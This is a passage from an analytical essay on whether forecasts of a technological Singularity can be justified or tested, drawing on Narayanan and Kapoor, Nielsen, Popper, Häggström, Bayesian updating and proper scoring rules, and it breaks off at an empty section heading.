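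Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers and then work among colleagues who believe the same. People who worry about extinction may also be more likely to take up forecasting. Both suspicions are plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low.

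### From extinction to a Singularity

Only part of this argument applies to a Singularity. An AI that kills everyone has to escape human control first, but a Singularity could happen with people still in charge. That removes one of the two main uncertainties.

It also makes some past cases more relevant. In Hanson's version, a Singularity is a sudden jump in the rate of economic growth. The industrial revolution was such a jump, so it belongs in the reference class, although that class has very few members. The industrial revolution may be no evidence about whether people would lose control of a superintelligent AI.

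Exaggerated estimates of rare risks are hard to detect, which is a serious problem if one forecaster says 1% and another says one in a million. This problem also matters less for many disputes about the Singularity, which are between numbers such as 5% and 40%. A record of forecasts can show much more easily whether someone exaggerates in that range.

Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasting AI milestones because a forecaster can build up a record on them, but they warn that the milestones people choose are often too easy. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, but only because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, from which they think a government can learn very little. A Singularity could be seen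 as a very large milestone, and one defined as a yearly doubling of world output would not be too easy. But a forecaster who is good at predicting exam results might be bad at predicting such a doubling.

### Breaking the Singularity into steps

If nobody can justify a number for the whole event, it might help to estimate its parts. The physicist Michael Nielsen tried this around 2010 in a blog post, *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* He took three events from Vinge's essay:

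- A: within 100 years, people build computers of at least human intelligence.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence, and become far more intelligent than people.
- C: this transforms the world beyond recognition, which is the Singularity.

On this account C requires B and B requires A, so:

p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A)

Here p(B|A) is the probability of B if A happens. Someone who gives each factor 0.5 gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%.

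Nielsen asked which values a reasonable person could hold, rather than arguing for particular ones, and for p(A) he answered 0.1 to 0.9. He thought anyone who said 0.01 was claiming an insight into the brain and computers that nobody had, while anyone who said 0.99 was ignoring unknown obstacles and the chance of a major setback to civilisation, which he put at a few per cent or more. He was worried about overconfidence in general. In a 1960 experiment, people who were 100% certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time.

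Nielsen used the same range, 0.1 to 0.9, for p(B|A), and 0.2 to 0.9 for p(C|B). The lowest product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 1 in 500, and the highest is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73. With narrower ranges for people of moderate views, he got roughly 1% to 50%. He concluded that anyone who dismisses the Singularity as nonsense should give a careful argument for why it won't happen.

Even the moderate range doesn't justify 20%. Much of its width comes from multiplying the factors together. If each factor may lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, every extra factor multiplies the ratio of the highest product to the lowest by nine.

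| Number of steps | Lowest product | Highest product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 1% | 81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 35% |

One of Nielsen's readers made the related objection that a sceptic could make the total as small as he liked by splitting A into further steps, such as people allowing the machines to run without crippling restrictions, and giving each a modest probability. Nielsen replied that the probabilities of the smaller steps have to agree with the probability of the larger one. Suppose the sceptic adds four conditions about people letting the machines operate freely and gives each a probability of 0.5. Together they have a probability of 1/16, so he is claiming a 94% chance that people would keep such machines locked away. Since people have hardly ever kept an important technology locked away for long, he should conclude that his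 0.5s were too low.

Nielsen is right about that, but his answer leaves open which events should get the range of 0.1 to 0.9. If he had applied it directly to the Singularity, his sceptic could have gone no lower than 10%. Because he applied it to three steps (with a slightly higher minimum for the last), the sceptic can go down to 0.2% on the same evidence.

The formula also fails if a Singularity can happen without one of the steps. Hanson's version needs only machines that are about as good as people at most mental tasks, so C could follow A without B. Suppose all three factors are 0.5, and there is also a 40% chance of a Singularity if A happens but B doesn't. That second route adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10%, raising the total from 12.5% to 22.5%.

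Breaking the event into steps is more useful for finding out where people disagree. Someone who says 2% and someone who says 40% may discover they agree about A and B and differ only about C. Nielsen had met sceptics who thought superintelligent machines would take no interest in us, and others who thought a shortage of clever ideas isn't what holds civilisation back. People can argue about those claims. But multiplying the factors doesn't supply evidence for any of them, so each still has to be estimated from past cases, a theory or someone's judgement.

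### Estimates that bin Laden was in Abbottabad

Governments do sometimes act on judgement alone. In spring 2011, American intelligence officers suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. He was either there or not, and nobody could look up how often such suspicions had been right. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, collected the estimates that President Obama reportedly heard:

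| Who | Estimate | Possible reason to adjust it |
|---|---|---|
| Leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden | 95% | May have trusted the team's own evidence too much |
| Most of those present | about 80% | |
| Michael Morell, deputy director of intelligence | 60% | Wary after the mistaken judgement that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction |
| "Red team" of analysts | 30% or 40% | Had instructions to look for weaknesses in the case |

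Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion". In Friedman and Zeckhauser's account, he decided that the odds were about 50/50. A week after the raid, he told a television interviewer that it had been "a 55-45 situation", according to *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (WUSF, 2014). *The Point Of Probabilities*, published on the economist John Kay's website, denies that Obama was estimating the odds at 50/50. He may have meant only that he had to decide without knowing, in which case he was disregarding the numbers.

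Friedman and Zeckhauser think Obama's advisers should have combined their estimates for him. Suppose you draw a marble from one of two urns that you can't tell apart, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%. Your chance of drawing red is 60%, the average of the two. If you act as though it were 50%, you are treating the 40% urn as the likelier one without any reason to. The simple average of the estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%. The red team's job was to be sceptical, so its estimate deserved less weight, which would push the average higher. If Obama did settle on 50%, he gave the most weight to the least credible estimates.

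This is good advice when the estimates are fairly close and someone knows the people who made them. It helps less when the estimates differ by orders of magnitude. The average of 10% and one in a million is about 5%, and it stays there if the sceptic lowers her estimate to one in a billion. The combined estimate then depends almost entirely on how much weight each person gets, and nobody has a long record of Singularity forecasts on which to base those weights.

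Friedman and Zeckhauser also want analysts to separate a probability from their confidence in it. They recommend reporting an estimate's "responsiveness", meaning how far new information might move it. They imagine three reports that Obama might have received, each with a 70% chance that bin Laden was in the compound. In the first, the analysts have run out of ways to learn more and expect to say 60%, 70% or 80% in a month. In the second, they will probably go up to 80%, but there is a 20% chance that they will drop to 50% and a 5% chance that they will rule out his presence. The third gives the president the best reason to wait, because there is a 35% chance that the analysts will confirm bin Laden is there, a 15% chance that they will rule it out, and a 50% chance that they will learn nothing.

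In all three reports, the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is still 70%. In the third it is 0.35 × 100% + 0.15 × 0% + 0.5 × 70% = 70%. A consistent forecaster's current estimate must always equal this average, because someone who expects to raise her estimate next month should raise it now.

In a later paper, *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people disagree, and how responsive the estimate is. In 2007, American analysts were almost certain that a building at al-Kibar in Syria was part of a weapons programme, but couldn't find the other parts of such a programme. The CIA's director therefore reported the conclusion with low confidence, and President Bush decided not to bomb the site. He also had time to wait, since the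 analysts thought the reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon. Friedman and Zeckhauser gave invented scenarios to 223 national security officials and found that each of the three parts separately affected the officials' judgements.

Narayanan and Kapoor use this scheme against forecasts of extinction from AI, which they say do badly on evidence and agreement. The same seems true of forecasts of the Singularity. A forecaster could say so: "I say 20%, other sensible people say anything from 1% to 60%, my evidence is mostly judgement, and I could change my mind a lot in five years." That is much more informative than "20%". Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, told the radio programme that the agency discouraged numbers because a figure like 67% suggests that analysts know what will happen when they don't. The forecaster's longer statement answers much of this worry, provided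 that people don't quote the 20% without the rest.

### Hickman's reply

Molly Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor write about policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", and readers may differ widely in how they understand that word. In 1951 the CIA reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union would attack Yugoslavia that year. According to *Words of estimative probability*, the interpretations of that phrase by the officials responsible for the report ranged from 20% to 80%.

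Hickman also argues that a changing number can be useful even if nobody can justify its exact value. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. *Al Jazeera* published an article on 9 February headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine", and Russia invaded on 24 February. The example shows that forecasters can learn about an event that has no clear reference class. But these forecasters had a lot of news to learn from and found out within weeks whether they were right.

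Hickman's main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is over whether evidence can change forecasts of extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think there is little evidence that could change anyone's mind, so forecasters mostly keep the opinions they started with. Hickman thinks that new benchmark results, new laws or a Chinese seizure of Taiwan's chip factories should change people's minds. If she is right, people who are repeatedly surprised by progress in AI should gradually lose credibility. Her view seems more plausible for a Singularity than for extinction, because faster progress in AI or a jump in economic growth would be direct evidence of a Singularity.

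Hickman gives an example in which a sceptic puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and a worrier puts it at 10%. Both would raise their estimates if AI helped someone shut down the American power grid for a day. The worrier gives that an 80% chance, so he would go up only to 10.2%. The sceptic gives it a 1% chance and would go up to one in a thousand. But the sceptic's numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of an attack followed by a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction already comes to 1 in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original estimate. Hickman's mistake supports her own case, since nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had said "very unlikely" both times.

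### Does the doubt apply to low numbers too?

If no method can tell a 1% risk of extinction from a one-in-a-million risk, no method can show that the risk is low, either. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, and Hickman asks by how much. Their claim is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, so it needs the same kind of support as the forecasts they criticise.

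They reply that the burden of proof isn't equal, because people who want governments to restrict freedom are relying on high estimates and so have to justify them. This is a reasonable rule about when governments may use force, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. It also doesn't help someone who has to plan without restricting anyone. A pension fund that invests for 2070 on the assumption of ordinary growth is acting as if a Singularity before then were unlikely, even if its managers have never named a number.

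Another reply is that a rough minimum is enough. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance that a technology humanity might not survive will arrive within a decade would justify urgent research and precautions. This argument doesn't require choosing between 5% and 20%, but Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone has justified the 1%.

In 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan published a longer essay about what they do expect, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute). They wrote that they were describing "the median outcome" and had "not tried to quantify probabilities". In slides for a talk on the same work, Narayanan wrote that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". In June 2026, he and Kapoor were still calling AI "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence" in their newsletter.

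Calling an outcome the median implies that the probability of a more dramatic outcome is at most 50%, but doesn't specify how far below 50% it is. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but argues that the important question is whether AI *might* change human life more than any earlier technology. A person could agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the median and still give a Singularity by 2100 a 20% chance.

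## Philosophical argument: what falsifiability asks of a Singularity claim

People who call the Singularity unfalsifiable usually have Karl Popper in mind. Whether they are right depends on how someone words the claim, as it did with the doubling of world output. Here are four versions, two of them with Kurzweil's date of 2045:

| Claim | What would refute it | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
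| "A Singularity will happen some day" | Nothing | A Singularity |
| "A Singularity will happen by 2045" | No Singularity by the end of 2045 | A Singularity by then |
| "A Singularity will never happen" | A Singularity | Nothing |
| "There is a 30% chance of a Singularity by 2045" | Nothing | Nothing |

The claims that an event will happen "some day" and that it will "never" happen contradict each other, so the event would prove the first and refute the second. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Popper pointed out that scientific laws have the same form as "never". The conservation of energy implies that there are no perpetual motion machines, and one working machine would refute it. The opposite claim, that such a machine exists somewhere, can't be refuted by observation. "A Singularity will happen some day" is slightly more open to refutation, because it would be false if humanity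 died out first, although nobody would be left to observe that.

By this standard, a sceptic who says "never" has made a scientific claim and a believer who says "some day" hasn't, but this doesn't make the sceptic more likely to be right. "Nobody will ever cure the common cold" is falsifiable, unlike "somebody will cure it some day", yet that gives us no reason to expect that it will never be cured. Popper recognised this in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957), where he wrote that he wanted to tell science from pseudo-science while knowing that pseudo-science "may happen to stumble on the truth".

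He also accepted "there is" claims as part of a larger theory. Chemists searched for element 72 without success until Niels Bohr used his theory of the atom to predict several of its properties. They then knew what to look for, and found the metal now called hafnium. A believer in the Singularity can likewise improve on "some day" by adopting a theory and using it to work out what people should see beforehand. The economist William Nordhaus did this kind of work when he derived what economic statistics should show if a Singularity were approaching.

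### Treating the very improbable as impossible

Popper had more trouble with probabilities. Suppose a physicist says that a coin is fair, and it then lands heads a thousand times in a row. She will drop the claim, but the thousand heads don't contradict it, because a fair coin has a tiny chance of doing that. Popper concluded that no finite number of observations can contradict a probability statement. He admitted that this seemed fatal to his account of science, because physicists routinely use probability statements and reject some of them.

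If scientists never rejected a probability claim, they would have to accept some absurd explanations. Popper imagined someone who explains gravity as luck. On this view, particles move at random, and for a while they have all happened to move as if they attracted one another. This is extremely improbable, but it would happen eventually in a universe that lasted long enough, so no observation rules it out.

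His solution was a rule for scientists to adopt, not a theorem he could prove. They should never attribute a reproducible effect to an accumulation of accidents, which in practice means treating extremely improbable results as impossible.

Popper argued that the exact threshold for calling a result too improbable hardly matters when the numbers are large. Suppose you toss a coin 100 times to test whether it is fair. If you reject only results that a fair coin would give less than once in a thousand tests, you will accept anything from about 34% to 66% heads. With a threshold of one in a million, you will accept about 26% to 74%. With a million tosses, both thresholds give the same range to one decimal place, 49.8% to 50.2%. A balloon contains so many gas molecules that no instrument could detect the difference between the two ranges.

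Popper's rule applies only to results that people can reproduce. He allowed that all the molecules in a small volume of gas might briefly gather in one part of it. But a physicist who saw this once and could never reproduce it wouldn't know whether she had really seen it or made a mistake.

Popper's rule cannot test the claim that there is "a 30% chance of a Singularity by 2045", because nobody can repeat the trial and neither outcome would be improbable enough to reject the claim. If a forecaster said 99.999% and no Singularity had occurred by 2045, most people would consider the forecast refuted, although the result would still not meet Popper's requirement of repetition. His later propensity theory gave single events a probability but no way to test it.

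The rule is easier to apply to a forecaster than to a forecast. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance to each of a thousand unrelated events and 600 of them happen, we can reject the claim that she is well calibrated. However, mathematicians have proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can pass some calibration tests.

### Marx's revolution

Popper arrived at falsifiability partly by thinking about a failed forecast of a revolution. In 1919 he was a teenager in Vienna, just after the Austrian Empire collapsed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts that he was briefly a Marxist. His friends admired Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler for how much their theories explained. A Marxist could find confirmation on every page of a newspaper, even in what it left out.

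That year Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse. Einstein had calculated that the Sun's gravity would bend their light and shift their apparent positions. If the photographs had shown no shift, his theory would have been wrong. Popper could not think of any human behavior that would refute Adler's theory. If one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another dies trying to save the child, Adler could say that both men felt inferior and needed to prove their courage, the first by committing a crime and the second by attempting a rescue.

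Marx, by contrast, expected workers under capitalism to grow poorer until they overthrew it, first in the most industrialised countries. Wages in those countries rose instead, and the great Marxist revolution came in 1917 in Russia, where most people were peasants. Popper concluded that Marx's early predictions about the coming revolution were testable and false.

Marx's followers then reinterpreted the theory and the evidence until the two agreed again. Lenin argued that capitalists were using profits from the colonies to buy off the better-paid workers. Later Marxists could say the same of the welfare state. On that reading, rising wages are a bribe that postpones the revolution and falling wages bring it closer, so either would fit the theory. Popper called this kind of reinterpretation a "conventionalist twist". He thought it saved Marxism from refutation but meant it could no longer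 claim to be a science.

A critic might therefore make two different complaints about a forecast. One is that it was never testable, like Adler's theory, in which case the critic can only ask for something more definite. The other is that it was testable and failed, and that people then made it untestable, as happened with Marx's forecast. In that case the critic can point to the failure itself. Someone who calls the Singularity "unfalsifiable" should say which complaint he is making, because the second doesn't apply to a believer who has never given a date.

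Rescuing a theory isn't always wrong. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus wasn't moving as Newton's theory required. They kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. But they also calculated where the planet had to be, so their assumption could have failed within a night of searching. In 1846 an observer pointed a telescope there and found Neptune.

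Suppose a man predicts that world output will double within a single year before 2045. When it doesn't, he says that official statistics miss most of what the new machines produce. He may be right, since economists already have trouble counting free goods. But he should then, like the astronomers, name something else that would have changed if his theory were true, such as working hours or life expectancy, and give up the theory if it hasn't.

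Sceptics can rescue a failed forecast too. "There will never be a Singularity" is falsifiable only if the sceptic keeps to one definition. He might predict that no machine will ever design a better machine and then, when one does, object that it only followed a method people had taught it. His claim would then be as hard to falsify as the claim that a Singularity will happen some day.

### Can anyone predict a discovery?

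Popper's best-known argument against forecasting history doesn't depend on falsifiability. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked the view that history follows laws from which people can predict its course. The preface gives the argument in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
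3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that does for historians what physics does for astronomers.
5. So historicism has set itself an impossible task.

The argument depends mainly on the second step. If a scientist could work out today the theory she will discover in 2040, she would have discovered it today. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper's more general claim that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict "its own future results". The argument closely resembles Yampolskiy's proof that nobody can predict every decision of a mind cleverer than their own.

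A Singularity seems to be the kind of event Popper had in mind. It depends on discoveries that nobody has made, and would lead to many more. Masrani uses the argument in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* (2021) against people who plan for the arrival of superintelligence. (Longtermism is the view that we should give great weight to how our actions affect the far future.) He says Popper proved it impossible to predict the future of humanity.

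Masrani mainly objects to confusing laws with trends. Astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061 because the law of gravity will still hold then, but a trend can stop at any time. A child who is one foot tall after a year and two feet tall after two will not be fifty feet tall at fifty. Masrani thinks people who extrapolate from faster chips to a Singularity make the same mistake. He quotes Popper's claim that a historicist "cannot imagine a change in the conditions of change".

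Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had argued that AI forecasts differ from climate forecasts only in degree. Masrani replied that climate scientists rely on physical laws, which is true of part of their work. They can calculate how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet, but how much people will emit by 2080 depends on inventions that nobody has made yet. Any forecast of the temperature in 2100 therefore requires a guess about the growth of knowledge. Daniel is right about that part of climate forecasting, and it would be odd to stop planning for a warmer world because the forecasts require such a guess.

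Popper's conclusion was also narrower than Masrani's summary of it. He wrote that the argument doesn't rule out every kind of social prediction, and that economists can still test theories by predicting what will happen under certain conditions. For example, an economist could predict that growth will accelerate if machines take over research and new ideas don't become much harder to find. Popper would have called "There will be a Singularity by 2045" a prophecy because it states no conditions.

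In *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity*, the philosopher Mark Silcox places the Singularity on the border between prophecy and what Popper called technological prediction. Popper's example of a prophecy was the forecast that a typhoon is coming, whereas a technological prediction tells people how to build a shelter that will survive one. Silcox argues that the Singularity is hard to place because people regard it both as a product of human ingenuity and as a sign of the permanent limits of human reason. An engineer can say something useful about what it would take to build a machine that designs machines, but predicting what such machines would go on to do is much closer to prophecy.

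Popper dedicated his book to the victims of the belief in "Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny". He had been drawn to that belief himself as a young man, when he thought that if communism was bound to come, he had a duty to help it along, since resistance would only add to the deaths. Someone who gives the Singularity a 20% chance isn't quite a historicist in this sense, because she thinks it probably won't happen by the date she gives. Masrani expects this reply and rejects it, because he thinks talk of probabilities and expected values disguises the same kind of prophecy. He has a point if she got her 20% by extending a trend and then lowering the result.

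Christian Perone makes a more modest complaint in *The same old historicism, now on AI* (2017). He objects to people who present Kurzweil's predictions as science. He says repeatedly that he isn't criticising the predictions themselves, which he thinks are worth discussing. His objection is fair against anyone who treats exponential progress as a law of nature, but a forecaster can accept it and keep her forecast.

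### What Wiles didn't know

One critic of long-range forecasts illustrates the growth-of-knowledge argument with Fermat's Last Theorem. On the morning of 19 September 1994, the mathematician Andrew Wiles was close to giving up on his proof when he took a last look at why his method had failed and suddenly saw how to make it work. Nobody knew more about the problem, yet an hour earlier he would have said that he was beaten. The critic concludes that people can't estimate how far away a discovery is, because until they have made it they don't know what is missing. On this argument, AI as clever as people could be one insight or a hundred insights away.

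A reader answered the critic with a hypothetical bet at odds of 100 to 1, either that there will be a commercially viable fusion power plant by 2030 or that there won't. Anyone who prefers one side, the reader argued, has an opinion about the timing of a discovery. The critic said that he would choose a side, but that his choice would express a feeling and give no information about the physics.

Anyone who gives that reply concedes more than it seems, because you can estimate when someone will make a discovery without knowing what it will be. Suppose mathematicians keep a list of 100 famous unsolved problems, replace each one they solve, and have solved about two a year for fifty years. Without understanding any of the proofs, you could expect them to solve about twenty problems in the next decade. That estimate is compatible with Popper's argument, which shows only that you can't write down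 the proofs in advance.

Wiles's despair doesn't show that mathematicians are bad at judging how close they are to a solution. Even a well-calibrated mathematician will sometimes solve a problem on a day when she had given herself a 5% chance. To test mathematicians' judgment, someone would have to collect many such estimates, including those from people who then gave up.

Still, the critic is right that the Singularity is a bad case for this method. The method works for the list of problems because the list is long and its problems are solved at a steady rate. Nobody has a list of the discoveries a Singularity needs, or knows whether it would have three items or three hundred. A forecaster can reasonably assign probabilities to dates, but Popper's argument is a good reason to spread them over a wide range.

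The same argument also counts against confident claims that a Singularity won't happen. Masrani calls the statement "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" completely nonsensical. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.) But if nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, then nobody can know that the next fifty years won't bring the missing discoveries. He would need a further argument to treat the two forecasts differently.

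### Häggström and the vulgopopperians

Olle Häggström, a mathematician in Gothenburg, had already described this double standard in 2017. He uses the word "vulgopopperian" for someone who knows a little Popper, likes the example of the white swans, and uses it to put the whole burden of proof on whichever view they dislike. Such a person feels entitled to assume their own view is correct until their opponents produce a black swan.

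Häggström had two colleagues in mind, Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin. In May 2016 they gave a seminar attacking his book *Here Be Dragons* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. An article by Dubhashi and Lappin (2017), in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, argues along similar lines that much of the case for danger from superintelligence rests on "mere logical possibility". All three agreed that human intelligence is a product of physical processes and that much greater intelligence is possible in principle. They disagreed about whether people could build it soon. Häggström put the choice as two hypotheses:

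- H1: superintelligence is hard, and human technology won't achieve it by 2100 except perhaps by extreme luck.
- H2: superintelligence is relatively easy, and human technology could achieve it by 2100 if progress continues unhampered.

In Häggström's account, his colleagues treated H1 like the claim that "all swans are white". They could take it for granted until someone refuted it by building a superintelligence. They dismissed the arguments for H2 one at a time. Kurzweil, for example, had proposed scanning a human brain and copying its structure onto faster hardware. Dubhashi and Lappin mentioned one possible complication and moved on.

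Häggström then invents a critic with the opposite prejudice, whom he calls O.V. (for "other vulgopopperian"). O.V. says that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be some obstacle, such as a mathematical proof that people could find the right design only by blindly searching through an astronomical number of wrong ones. Since nobody has found such an obstacle, O.V. takes H2 for granted and calls H1 a mere logical possibility. Häggström thinks O.V. is being unreasonable in the same way as Dubhashi and Lappin.

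This is Häggström's own account of a seminar at which he was the target, but the point about O.V. holds whatever was said there. He asks people to hold both hypotheses to the same standard of evidence, which doesn't mean giving each a 50% chance. A sceptic who put H2 at 5%, arguing that most bold technological predictions fail, would be offering evidence for H1, which is all Häggström asks.

H1 is easier to test than H2. If someone builds a superintelligence in 2070, that will be strong evidence against H1, and its defenders could appeal only to the clause about luck. If nobody has built one by 2100, a believer in H2 can say that people could have done so but chose not to, or that a war prevented it. Dubhashi and Lappin could fairly object to that. Their objection would be a reason to reword H2, but it wouldn't make H1 more likely.

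When someone asked whether even a small chance of H2 might deserve attention, Dubhashi replied sarcastically that he didn't worry about a black hole appearing at CERN and destroying the world either. Häggström answered that physicists had studied that fear. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano had published detailed reasons for thinking the risk very small, and nobody had done the same for AI. Dubhashi asked whether he had to compute a probability for every crazy scenario before he could say that other things were more pressing. He doesn't have to, since nobody could do that. But he had spent much of a seminar on this scenario, and several researchers he took seriously enough to argue with didn't think it was crazy.

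Some of Bostrom's defenders make his argument too easy to criticise. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017) points out that Bostrom disclaims any precise prediction of when a breakthrough might come. According to the article, his argument depends on the logical possibility of an intelligence explosion, which few people deny. But logical possibility is a weak standard, since it is also logically possible that the Moon will turn into cheese. If Bostrom's argument had no other support, Dubhashi and Lappin would be right. Häggström's defence is better because he says there is evidence for H2 and asks people to weigh it.

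### Twenty quiet years

Bayes' rule can weigh a Singularity claim against the evidence without requiring a refutation or a burden of proof. It multiplies your prior credence in each hypothesis by the probability of what happened if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a woman is undecided between two hypotheses and gives each a credence of 50%. On one, there is a 5% chance of a Singularity every year until it happens. On the other, it never happens. Twenty years then pass without a Singularity. If the chance really was 5% a year, the probability of twenty quiet years in a row was 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. If there was never going to be a Singularity, it was 1. Her credence in "5% a year" is now:

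(0.5 × 0.36) / (0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.26

| Quiet years | Probability of this many quiet years at 5% a year | Her credence in "5% a year" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 60% | 37% |
| 20 | 36% | 26% |
| 40 | 13% | 11% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% |

A single year without a Singularity doesn't refute the claim that one has a 5% chance of happening each year, but it makes the claim slightly less credible. After a century without one, the claim has almost no credibility left. Popper rejected the idea that evidence makes theories more or less probable, but refutation fits into this kind of updating as the extreme case. The claim that a Singularity will never happen gives it a probability of zero, so if one happens, credence in that claim drops to zero at once.

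The result depends on the starting probability, which the rule doesn't supply. Someone who began 90% confident in "5% a year" would still be 76% confident after twenty quiet years, and someone who began 10% confident would be about 4% confident. They would still disagree, but both would have had to lower their confidence because of those twenty years.

The same method works on "a 30% chance by 2045". Suppose you trust two forecasters equally, and one says 30% while the other says 1%. If there is no Singularity by 2045, your trust in the first falls only from 50% to 41%, because she gave that outcome a 70% chance. If there is one, it rises to 97%. A forecast that neither outcome can refute can therefore still gain or lose credibility, though in this case the absence of a Singularity would be only weak evidence against the 30% forecast.

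The calculation depends only on whether a Singularity has happened, so a year in which machines took over much of the work of designing machines would still count as "quiet". Someone who has said in advance what they expect to come before a Singularity can learn from such a year too.

A believer can also go on expecting a Singularity after many quiet years, sometimes for good reasons. Suppose the woman adds a slower hypothesis, on which the chance is 0.5% a year, and gives each of the three a credence of one third. After twenty quiet years she has 16% in "5% a year", 40% in "0.5% a year" and 44% in "never". Her credence in the fast hypothesis has fallen by more than half, but her credence that there will be a Singularity some day has fallen only from 67% to 56%, because much of what the fast hypothesis lost went to the slow one. Her reasoning is sound, because twenty years aren't long enough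 to tell a chance of 0.5% a year from no chance at all.

If her theory is that nothing will happen before 2060, quiet years before then shouldn't affect her credence. That is fair as long as she doesn't change the date. If in 2060 she moves the date to 2090 only because 2060 has arrived, she has done what Popper accused Marx's followers of doing.

A long list of routes to superintelligence isn't a fault in itself, though other critics complain that Bostrom describes so many that anyone who rules one out will always find another. Aeroplanes can crash for many reasons, but claims about aviation safety can still be tested. Suppose a believer names three independent routes and gives each a 10% chance of leading to a Singularity this century. The chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. If researchers rule out one route, she should lower her estimate to 19%. If she then adds a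 fourth route, also at 10%, and returns to 27%, her critic can ask why she left it off the original list.

No such calculation is possible for someone who says only that the Singularity will happen "some day". She has not said how surprising a year without it would be, so nobody can work out how much twenty such years should lower her confidence.

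## Mathematical results on testing forecasters

A forecast of a Singularity by 2100 will get only one score, but the forecaster can make hundreds of other forecasts in the meantime. What those other forecasts show about her depends on how many there are and how people score them.

### Why honesty pays under the Brier score

Suppose a forecaster's credence is q and she reports p. Her Brier score will be (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so she expects:

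q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the term (p − q)² depends on what she reports, and it is zero when p = q. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) uses this squared distance to measure how far a forecast is from the true probability. Under the logarithmic score, misreporting increases her expected loss by q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which is also zero when p = q and positive otherwise.

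Some reasonable-looking scores aren't proper, such as the absolute error, the gap between p and the outcome. A forecaster with a credence of 20% expects an absolute error of 0.2(1 − p) + 0.8p = 0.2 + 0.6p, so she does best by saying 0%.

An average Brier score is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. Refinement measures how well the forecaster separates rainy days from dry ones. Foster and Hart (2023) imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25, a difference due entirely to refinement.

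Proper scores all reward honesty, but they can rank forecasters differently on refinement. Foster and Hart (2026) construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of whom does at least as well as the other on the Brier score but worse on another proper score.

### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose again that the chance of rain is 20% every day. One forecaster always says 20% and her rival always says 10%. The forecast closer to the observed frequency of rain gets the better Brier score, so the first forecaster wins if it rains on more than 15% of the days. Over N days, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of 0.4/√N. She has a 95% chance of winning when the 5 percentage points between 20% and 15% equal about 1.645 standard deviations, which takes about 170 days.

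| Her rival always says | Days before she has a 95% chance of being ahead |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 50 |
| 10% | about 170 |
| 15% | about 700 |
| 19% | about 17,000 |

Halving the gap between the forecasters quadruples the number of days needed to tell them apart. This is manageable for weather forecasters, who get a result every day, but American presidential elections happen only once every four years.

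### Presidential elections

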